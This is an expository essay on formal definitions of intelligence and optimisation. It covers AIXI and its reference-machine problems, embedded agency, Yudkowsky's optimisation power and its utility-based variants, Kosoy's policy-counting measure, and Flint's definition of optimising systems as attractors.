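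For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses and two rounds. In the first environment, which has complexity 1, only the left button gives a reward, which is ½ per press. In the second, which has complexity 3, only the right button gives that reward. The weights are ½ and ⅛, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to add up to 1. If AIXI presses left and gets a reward, it presses left again. If it gets no reward, the first hypothesis's weight drops to zero and AIXI presses right. This plan gives an average total reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. Starting with the right button gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6, so AIXI starts with the left.

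AIXI gets the highest score because it maximises the average that defines the score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that a policy has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence exactly when it is the best policy for an agent whose initial beliefs are the weights in the formula.

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. To find an environment's complexity, we would have to run every program shorter than the best description we have and see whether any of them also describes the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A search may find shorter descriptions, but we can't be sure that it has found the shortest. Even if we knew every environment's complexity, working through every possible future would be impractically slow. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike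 and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable policies can still score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Later rewards count for less in the paper's version of the measure, so a long enough table of AIXI's early moves would score almost as well, although we have no general way to work out its entries.

AIXI therefore serves as a theoretical ideal, although the AI researcher Richard Ngo does not consider it a simple theory of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still treats this kind of universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes it as theoretically well understood.

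### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, plays the role of the language. The one we choose for measuring complexity is called the *reference machine*.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are ½, ¼ and ⅛. Policy A scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others. Policy B scores 0 in the first and 1 in the others. A's intelligence is 0.5 and B's is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A ranks higher. On another reference machine, the same environments have complexities 3, 1 and 2. Now A gets 0.125 and B gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so B ranks higher even though both policies behave exactly as before.

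Mathematicians usually ignore the choice of machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant, and most results about complexity hold only up to an added constant anyway. The change is bounded because one universal machine can run another's programs if we first give it a translating program, whose length doesn't depend on the program we want to run. In the toy case, no complexity changed by more than 2 bits.

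But adding a constant to an environment's complexity multiplies its weight by a constant. A 2-bit change can alter a weight by a factor of 4, and a 20-bit change by a factor of about a million. If a 2-bit change lowers one policy's score by a factor of 4 and raises another's by the same factor, it can reverse any lead smaller than sixteenfold. Leads that large are hard to get because some simple environments pay the full reward whatever the agent does, so every policy earns something.

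Legg and Hutter recognised that rankings can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, and they found that the order of their simple agents was fairly stable across natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter later proved that the ranking can be almost anything if the machine is unrestricted.

Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. On some universal machines, this environment has such a short program that it gets most of the weight. Suppose AIXI gives it ten times as much weight as all its ordinary hypotheses together, or about 0.91 against 0.09. Deviating then earns nothing with probability 0.91, and the total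 reward is never more than 1, so AIXI values deviating at about 0.09 at most. If it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing nothing, it does nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the dogmatic environment and the ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations until it deviates.

On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI with a badly chosen dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. Leike and Hutter also show that an unmodified AIXI can score this low if a different machine is used for scoring. This machine puts almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. On yet another machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

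Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, a result that doesn't depend on the weights. It means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever another policy acts differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first policy's action and punishes the other's.

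Prediction is much less sensitive to the reference machine. If we use the same weights only to predict a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds a limited number of mistakes. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent doesn't see what would have followed the actions it avoided. The constants can still matter for prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that changing the machine preserves the form of certain guarantees for trained predictors, but that the constants grow exponentially with the length of the translator. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that the probabilities two universal priors assign to the same sequence can differ by any factor.

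Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Requiring short programs for translating to and from a standard machine may not exclude dogmatic ones. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine like the one above needs only about four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the complexity of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is very simple. This test also requires choosing a standard machine. Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

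Two papers address the choice of universal machine for prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine and state their background knowledge separately, after which the exact choice of machine matters little. This convention would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't make one ranking more correct than another. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines. The result is equivalent to an ordinary universal prior, so the choice remains, now in how the machines are weighted.

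Another reply is to change the agent so that it explores more than AIXI does and can learn that a dogma is false. Leike and Hutter cite a policy called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because once the agent is in a bad situation it can't escape, even the best policy does badly. Most people would therefore not want this guarantee from a real agent.

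### The agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. The paper compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it and made of the same material, and no clean line separates her inputs and outputs from everything else.

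AIXI is like Alexei. Its hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and return observations and rewards, and AIXI can't be inside any of them, because they are computable and it isn't. Suppose a robot ran AIXI. In reality, someone could hit the robot's computer with a hammer and change how it chooses actions. In AIXI's hypotheses, the hammer can only affect its observations and rewards, and AIXI will go on choosing the best action. It can't represent an upgrade to its own reasoning either. The intelligence measure also assumes that the agent's way of choosing actions can't be changed, because *V*(π, μ) is the reward for following one policy from start to finish, and a damaged agent may no longer follow it.

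Demski and Garrabrant are happy to use theories that nobody can run if these help us understand things that people can run, so AIXI's impracticality doesn't bother them. Their concern is that an agent inside its world has to solve problems that Alexei doesn't have. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. It can't calculate its average reward in the cases where it takes the $10, because those cases have probability zero, so it would have to divide by zero.

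Using logic instead of probability can make things worse. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each action would earn, and takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 would earn $5 and taking the $10 would earn nothing. If it does take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its condition is false. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent can find the proof, given enough time to search, so it takes the $5.

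An embedded agent also can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, since the model would have to be as big as the agent. The true world may therefore not be among its hypotheses. Even then, AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the known optimality results for its actions assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

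### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work tries to put AIXI inside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, began with the most direct change, a *joint AIXI* that treats its own actions as part of the data, as if the same unknown program produced both the actions and the observations. In a post introducing the paper, Wyeth wrote that people commonly claimed AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but that no solid formal proof had turned up.

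In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, each response repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them, so they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter found that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

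A stronger approach deals with agents that must predict one another. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each simulate the other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither ever finishes. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses one to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over the class. Unlike AIXI, these agents can therefore be among their own hypotheses. Even if they don't know the game at the start, with some added exploration they learn to play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by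 changing strategy alone.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply this to *Self-AIXI*, a 2023 agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones instead of planning them. Earlier work suggested that Self-AIXI would come to act like AIXI, but assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies for which this assumption holds, though they note that another technical condition in the earlier argument remains unproved.

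*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its agents consider hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves. This can change which action is best, as in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it cooperates. The paper shows that preferring simple universes encourages this reasoning, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should choose this way, so the repair depends partly on a disputed theory of rational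 choice.

Reflective oracles also bring these agents a little closer to something we could run. Some of them are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can approximate them more and more closely, but we can't compute how close the approximation is at any point. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a stronger computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. But the players must all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that hard to justify for separate agents, though it is more reasonable for one agent predicting itself.

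Unlike Emmy, who is smaller than her world and can't work out everything that follows from her beliefs, the repaired agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Faster hardware, for example, wouldn't help it reason, because it can already finish any calculation it needs. In a much earlier proposal, Orseau and Ring treated the agent as a collection of bits inside the program that runs the universe, so the universe can damage or rewrite it like anything else. Wyeth and Hutter think this proposal captures all the problems of being embedded, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

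## Optimisation as hitting a small target, measured in bits

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring optimisation by how unlikely it was that chance would produce an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. He introduced this definition in a blog post also titled *Optimization* and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It applies to a single outcome, so unlike universal intelligence it doesn't require an average over every computable environment, and it doesn't require a clean line between an agent and its world.

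Yudkowsky's first example is a Toyota Corolla. Its atoms could form an enormous number of arrangements, almost none of which would be vehicles. Most of those that ran would still suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Its designers therefore had to hit a tiny target, even though it isn't the best possible car.

To measure how tiny, we need a preference ordering and a list of possible outcomes. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, *x*, divide by the number of all outcomes, and convert the fraction to bits:

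OP(*x*) = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as *x* ÷ all outcomes).

Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits of *optimisation power* (OP). If a system achieves the third best of 1,024 outcomes, three outcomes are at least that good, so the system scores −log₂(3/1,024), or about 8.4 bits. The best outcome scores 10 bits, and the worst scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good.

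This treats all 1,024 outcomes as equally likely. Suppose instead that, without the system, there was already a 50% chance of getting one of the top three. The third-best outcome now scores −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The outcome and the ordering are the same, so the other 7.4 bits came entirely from assuming equal likelihood.

The more general formula therefore replaces counting with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimising. The score is −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky describes it as how surprised you would be by the result if you believed there were no optimisation processes around.

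On this reading, a high score is evidence that something was optimising, though a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out an exception. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

We also have to know the ordering before we look at the outcome. If you toss a coin 30 times and then decide that something wanted exactly that sequence, the result scores 30 bits, whatever it was. Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute a preference to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what we observe. Stating a preference for one particular sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, which is no shorter than writing down the sequence.

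### The default distribution

Counting outcomes gives a kind of default distribution, but it depends on which outcomes we list. For example, suppose a program has to print a whole number, smaller numbers rank higher, and it prints 0. The program scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if there is room for twenty, even though the second task is no harder.

We could use our actual predictions instead. Suppose a robot tidies a room, and we thought the room had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits. If we had put the chance at one in a million, it would have scored about 20 bits for the same work.

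*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reviews several versions of the measure, and its readers argued mostly about this point. One reader said that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution could reflect that if we knew how likely tacos were to turn up in each place, but the reader thought that finding the right default was basically the whole problem of saying what makes a task hard. Another objected that nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so nothing would be an optimiser. The reply was that the surprise is conditional. You can know that the robot will tidy the room and still ask how likely a tidy room would be if the robot weren't there.

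That reply works for the robot because we can easily imagine the room without it. The case is harder when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To score the friend, we might use a default in which the car turns at random at every junction. Your own beliefs don't contain that default, because you expect to arrive whichever way the friend turns. To get it, you would have to remove the friend's competence from your beliefs and leave everything else alone, which requires already knowing where the optimiser is and what belongs to it. So we can use the measure to score how strongly a known optimiser is working, but it is not much help in finding one.

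*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a more mechanical way to get a default. We replace the agent with a reference agent, perhaps one that always takes a "null action", and see what happens in the same environment. For a thermostat, the null action might be to leave the heater off. For a chess engine, it could be resigning, letting the clock run out or playing random legal moves. If the engine resigns by default, its default chance of winning is zero and any win scores infinitely many bits. We also have to choose when to measure, since the default distribution for a room after ten minutes differs from the one after ten hours.

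### Gas and solved games

The same post gives an awkward example in which two kinds of gas start in separate halves of a container and then mix. If we rank states by entropy (roughly, how disordered they are), the gas moves up the ranking, although no part of it is responsible for the improvement. It seems wrong to call this optimisation.

The gas's score depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose a million molecules of a single gas start in the left half of a container and spread out. Afterwards, the number on the left will typically be within about 500 of half a million. If an outcome is the number of molecules on the left, there are 1,001 outcomes within 500 of an even split, out of 1,000,001, and the gas scores about 10 bits. If an outcome specifies which half each molecule is in, about 68% of outcomes are within 500 of an even split, and the gas scores about half a bit. The second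 count is the better default, because it matches what a gas does when left alone.

Yudkowsky's comparison with thermodynamics supports the same conclusion. In his example, a switch determines whether the world survives, and you don't know its position. You can force it into the right position, but the second law of thermodynamics requires you to put one bit of entropy somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. This counts as an improvement because you care about the switch and not about the photon. If you cared equally about every detail of the universe, you would have nowhere to put the waste, and optimisation would be impossible. A preference for high entropy would need no optimisation, because the second law already satisfies it.

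Some researchers would rather accept the gas as an example of optimisation. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Dovetail, defines optimisation as movement up an ordering of states over time, with no probabilities. By that standard a ball rolling down a hill is optimising, even though it contains no optimiser and no one has to think the bottom of the hill is better. Dovetail chose this broad definition because theorems with fewer assumptions apply to more systems. But Dovetail concedes that it is hard to compare how strongly two systems optimise using only an ordering. The comparison needs something more, such as a probability measure, and then we have to choose a default again. Alex Flint's definition, which requires a system to reach its target despite disturbances, avoids that choice.

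Solved games raise a different problem for the idea that optimisation is a matter of surprise. Shortly before Yudkowsky wrote, researchers built a program that provably plays perfect draughts from the usual starting position. Since nobody is surprised when it avoids losing, this idea seems to imply that the program optimises no more than water running downhill does.

Yudkowsky regards this conclusion as absurd. The default for a draughts program is something like random legal moves, and no other player of the game is more powerful relative to that default. The play only seems less impressive. Yudkowsky treats impressiveness as a separate and more complicated idea, because people take a certain amount of intelligence for granted. A solution that seems obvious to a human, and therefore unimpressive, might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. People also give a programmer credit once for writing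 a chess program, whereas under the measure the program earns credit for every game it wins.

A task can score more bits than another and yet be much easier. Suppose a program must print ten million bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a beginner could write the program in a minute. If the ten million bits must instead form an audio file of a good song, far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky responded that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random and be told whether each had worked. That is true, but it means the measure describes how small a target is, and is a poor guide to how hard the target is to hit by any method better than blind guessing.

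### Search and resources

A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post objected that if we ignore time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. It tries every option and keeps the best, so it always gets the maximum score without any insight.

In the post, Yudkowsky partly answers this by separating optimisation power from intelligence. He defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, so measuring it means dividing the bits by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but it needed billions of years and a whole planet, so he considers it stupid by human standards.

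Taken literally, the division gives odd results. If a search tries *N* options at random and keeps the best, its expected score grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Out of a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the best of a thousand random tries scores about 11 bits on average and the best of a million about 21, so a thousand times as many tries less than doubles the score. The ratio of bits to tries is highest for a search that makes a single random guess, which scores 1.4 bits on average. A fairer test would compare systems that have the same resources, or measure how much the search saved relative to blind guessing. Either way, someone has to decide how to weigh time against memory and energy.

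Another commenter noted that money and power also help people achieve unlikely things. A fool who learns the password to a forgotten bank account can hit targets that Einstein couldn't. Yudkowsky replied that he never meant a number of bits in one arbitrary domain to equal intelligence, which must also work across domains. This brings the idea closer to Legg and Hutter's, but makes it less simple than scoring a single outcome.

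### Adding utilities

An ordering of outcomes also leaves out how much better one is than another. Suppose a chess game would by default be equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. A draw then scores −log₂ ⅔, or 0.58 bits, whether the player thinks it is nearly as good as a win or barely better than a loss.

The gap matters most when actions have uncertain results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extend the measure to an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. A win scores 1.58 bits and a loss 0, so a coin toss between them averages 0.79 bits and has more optimisation power than a certain draw. But the chess player whose utility for a draw was 0.6 prefers the draw, because the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5.

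The average also gives credit for behaviour that doesn't improve on the default. Suppose the mouse on the ice chooses its direction by tossing a coin by default. It then gets the cheese half the time, so getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0. "Always go right" averages 0.70 bits, but the default itself averages 0.50, and "always go left", which does worse than the default, still averages 0.30.

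One way to fix the formula is to use utilities in it, but the score shouldn't depend on the utility function's arbitrary unit and zero point. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel try measuring every utility from that of the worst outcome. They then calculate the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the unit or zero point no longer changes the score.

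In the chess example, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, a win provides 1/1.6 of the total and scores 0.68 bits. A draw scores 0 whatever its utility, because wins and draws together provide everything above the level of a loss. So with three outcomes the repair doesn't even fix the case that motivated it. It is also sensitive to outcomes that never happen. If we add a catastrophe with utility −1,000 and probability zero, every real outcome looks about equally good by comparison, and a win goes back up to 1.58 bits. (The post says that such an outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but by its own definition the scores move towards those from the ordering alone.)

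John Wentworth's version turns the utility function into a goal distribution, as active inference does, and scores actions by how unsurprising their results would be under that distribution. This does reflect the size of differences in utility. But the bits are just rescaled units of utility, so if we value the mouse's cheese at 2 instead of 1, the gap between going right and going left doubles from 0.40 bits to 0.80.

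These attempts keep leading back to expected utility because the properties we want in a measure fix everything about it except its unit. We want it to average over outcomes, not depend on the unit or zero of utility, equal zero when an action leaves expected utility at its default level, and always rise with expected utility. Such a measure assigns each outcome a number, and the averages of those numbers rank all lotteries exactly as expected utility does. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the measure must be expected utility with the default as its zero.

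Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the requirement that the measure be an average over outcomes. He defines an action's optimisation power as the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action on average, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change. If an action makes things worse, its score is minus the smallest change that would reverse the loss. The coin-tossing mouse now gets 0, "always go right" gets 0.13 bits and "always go left" gets −0.12, so the order and signs are right. However, we can no longer say how much optimisation a particular outcome represents. A mouse that was certain to get the cheese would also score infinitely many bits, because no finite change rules out an outcome that the default allows.

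In some theoretical work, it is enough to treat optimising power as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a *Boltzmann optimiser*, which shifts probability smoothly towards states with higher values as its power increases. At power 0, the initial distribution is unchanged. In the paper's illustration, the two best states gain probability at power 1, and only the best does at power 10. This is convenient for studying the effects of stronger optimisation. However, doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the power, so we can't compare the power of two systems until we fix a common scale for their values.

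*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes from such difficulties that orderings alone may not be very useful, since most interesting environments involve chance and comparing agents in them requires numerical values. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended orderings by distinguishing optimisation from agency. Natural selection and the root-finding program can move up an ordering without a utility function because they never have to choose between gambles, but an agent does have to and so needs one. If that is right, the ordinal measure is adequate for optimisation in general but not for agents, the systems that worry people most.

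### Comparing policies

Yudkowsky also suggested scoring plans instead of results. If we know a system's utility function and can predict the effects of its plans, we can ask how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the one it chose. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, made this idea the basis of a formal measure. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, explains it as a count of the policies that would do better than the system's own. In bits, it is

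*g* = −log₂ P(a random policy has at least as high an expected utility).

Suppose the mouse can sniff which side the cheese is on before it moves. It has four deterministic policies. Following the smell gets the cheese with probability 0.75, always going right with 0.70, always going left with 0.30, and going against the smell with 0.25. If a random policy is equally likely to be any of these, following the smell scores 2 bits, always going right scores 1, always going left scores 0.42, and going against the smell scores 0.

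Luck no longer affects the result, so a mouse that follows the smell and slips on the ice still scores 2 bits. The unit and zero of utility don't matter either, because we use expected utilities only to rank policies. Since we compare the system with other policies in the same position, it gets no credit for wealth it would have had under any policy. The measure still doesn't depend on how much better one policy is than another, so sniffing is worth a whole bit although it raises the chance of cheese by only 0.05.

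The default distribution is now the one from which the random policy is drawn. Kosoy suggests giving simpler policies more weight, as Legg and Hutter did with environments. A policy whose shortest program has *n* bits then has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so it can't score more than *n* bits. The program that prints ten million identical bits is very short, so it gets a low score, as it should. A program that writes good songs would probably need to be much longer, and could score much higher.

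Length alone is not quite the right standard, however, because a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end if its running time were unlimited. Kosoy also describes a version that penalises computation as well as length. A brute-force search over *n* bits adds roughly the same penalty as writing those *n* bits into the program. Exhaustive search then no longer lets a program succeed with a low penalty, so a policy that only such a search could match can get a high score.

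So far we have assumed that we know the system's goal. To infer it, Kosoy scores possible utility functions and subtracts a penalty for complexity. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. A utility function that rewards exactly this sequence fits her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" fits just as well and is much simpler. The penalty also leaves Shah's constructed utility functions with a score near zero, because a function that merely restates a policy is about as complex as the policy. Kosoy penalises contrived beliefs too, since a dogmatic prior like Leike and Hutter's could make any behaviour look highly intelligent.

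Changing the reference machine changes Kosoy's score by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can reverse Legg and Hutter's ranking. That number can still be large compared with the scores of simple systems, so the advantage of Kosoy's score is greatest for very capable systems.

Kosoy wants to use the measure in a design called PreDCA, in which an AI would identify the agents around it, work out which of them created it, and infer that person's goals from their past actions. According to Soto, the most important requirement is that the framework give common-sense answers in messy real situations, but nobody has shown that it does. Kosoy conjectured that a high enough score would determine an agent's beliefs and goals closely enough for someone else to act well on them. Kosoy later came to think the formal statement was false but hoped another version would hold.

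## Optimisation as moving to a target state despite disturbance

If someone knocks down a half-built wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day and still finish the house. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases a definition of optimisation on this kind of recovery. We can apply the definition by disturbing a system and seeing whether it still gets to the same place, without the default distribution that Yudkowsky's measure needs.

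An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small set of states, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, which for the house means the builders, their food, the blueprint and the bricks. Flint therefore doesn't have to separate the agent from its environment, a division that causes problems for AIXI.

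Let *F* map each state of the system to the next state, and let the target set T be a small part of the basin B. From every state *x* in B, the sequence *x*, *F*(*x*), *F*(*F*(*x*)), … ends up in T. A disturbance moves the system to another state, and the system recovers if that state is also in B.

In dynamical systems theory, which studies states that change over time by a fixed rule, such a target set is called an *attractor*. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares the basin to the land whose surface water all drains to one low point. Flint acknowledges the connection, and Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of the essay that it leaves little new in the definition. Kosoy adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, since a system still in its basin must still be heading for the target. That is correct if the state description is complete, but the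 condition is still useful in practice because it specifies which experiment to run.

Some familiar systems fail the test. Billiard balls bouncing around a table eventually stop, but if you move one while they are rolling, they stop somewhere else. A satellite that gets a push goes into a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one. (Flint also gives the satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states that a system settles into. But an orbit that doesn't draw the satellite back isn't an attractor.)

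### The square-root program

Flint's main example is the root-finding program, which looks for the square root of 2 by minimising (*x*² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each step subtracts the slope times a fixed step size from the estimate. With a step size of 0.05, a first estimate of 1 leads to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and so on towards √2 (about 1.414).

If we overwrite the estimate with 1.8 while the program is running, the next estimates are 1.354 and 1.399, and they still approach √2. Flint points out that this is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong result if you overwrite a variable they are using.

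A larger change can make the program settle on the other side of zero. At 3, the slope is 84, so the program subtracts 4.2 and lands on −1.2. From there it settles at −√2. Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* (2023) compares this sort of method to feeling your way down a mountain in the dark, where a giant leap may carry you past the lowest point.

| Estimate replaced with | Next two estimates | Where the program ends up |
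|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.354, 1.399 | √2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334 | −√2 |
| 3.4 | −3.10, 1.62 | √2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6 | Nowhere: the estimates grow without limit |

The basin of √2 therefore has several pieces. It includes every number between 0 and about 2.65 and, after a gap, a narrow band that includes 3.4. *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2021) describes far more intricate basins.

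The program doesn't find √2 from every first estimate, although Flint writes that the estimate can be any number. The slope is zero at exactly 0, so a program that starts there stays there. Flint's step size of 0.001 is much safer than 0.05, but the estimates still grow without bound if the first one is above about 22.4. With either step size, a program that starts at −1 finds −√2.

We could put both square roots in the target set, since Flint allows targets with several members, such as the low points of a bumpy valley. The jump from 3 to −1.2 would then count as a recovery, but someone who needed the positive root would still have the wrong answer. Once we choose a target set, the program's rule determines the basin, but the definition doesn't specify which target set to choose.

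It is also unclear what it means for the target to be smaller than the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes that the comparison makes little sense for infinite sets, since a tiny interval around √2 contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers. We could compare lengths instead. The main piece of the basin is 2.65 long, and a target of "within 0.01 of √2" is 0.02 long, so the program narrows the range by a factor of about 132, or 7 bits. But if we describe the same states by 1/*x*, that piece of the basin stretches from 0.38 to infinity and the factor is infinite. Flint's definition avoids the need for a default distribution only until we ask how strongly a system optimises. We then need a way to measure the size of a set of states, and choosing one is about as hard as choosing a default distribution.

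### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if you push it sideways or carry it back up the slope, but not if you build a wall in its way or reshape the ball into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the wall, so the system with the robot is more robust. Flint imagines a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a very capable robot, so optimisation comes in degrees.

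However, the robot adds weaknesses. If someone flips the sign of one number in its memory, it may carry the ball to the top of the hill. No change that small would stop a ball without a robot from rolling down. The system with the robot is therefore more robust to some disturbances and less robust to others, and Flint doesn't give a rule for weighing them against each other.

*Duality* is how cleanly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to tell apart. A tree also moves towards a small set of states, those in which it is fully grown, and it is extremely robust. If you cut off a branch it keeps growing, and if you cut it down it may sprout a new trunk. But we can't divide the tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Its DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell,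 and every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but we couldn't find it in the patch of ground where this one is growing.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally good at reaching its target. The change of sign retargeted the robot. To retarget the ball, we would have to reshape the valley. The tree is in between, because we could change the shape of its leaves by changing its DNA, but we would have to do so in every cell. Flint suggests that retargetable systems may be close to what we mean by agents. A small design mistake could also do the most damage in these systems, since they would then overcome obstacles on the way to the wrong target.

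*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines two of these measures. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. An agent is a pattern *p* of live cells, and its surroundings are another pattern *c*. Let *c*(*p*) be the board formed by placing *p* in *c*. The pattern *p* is *robust* for a target P within a set of surroundings C if *c*(*p*) eventually reaches P for every *c* in C. It is *retargetable* for a set of targets if, for each target in the set, some small change to *p* makes it robust for that target within the same C.

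An "eater", for example, is a pattern that can absorb small moving patterns called gliders and return to its original shape. It is robust for the target "a board with only the eater on it", as long as the surroundings contain only gliders heading towards it. A "glider gun" produces a stream of gliders, and we can retarget it to any quarter of the board by rotating it.

In the formal version, robustness and retargetability may conflict. People can build a computer out of Life cells and retarget it by changing its input. But the computer isn't robust to surroundings where a glider will hit its input and change it. More generally, if a small change can give a system a new target, the environment may make that change by accident.

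The post leaves open how to measure the size of a target or of a change. It originally counted the trivial case of an empty board as an optimising system, because small clumps of live cells placed on it die out. But such clumps also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so by that standard every finite pattern would be an optimising system.

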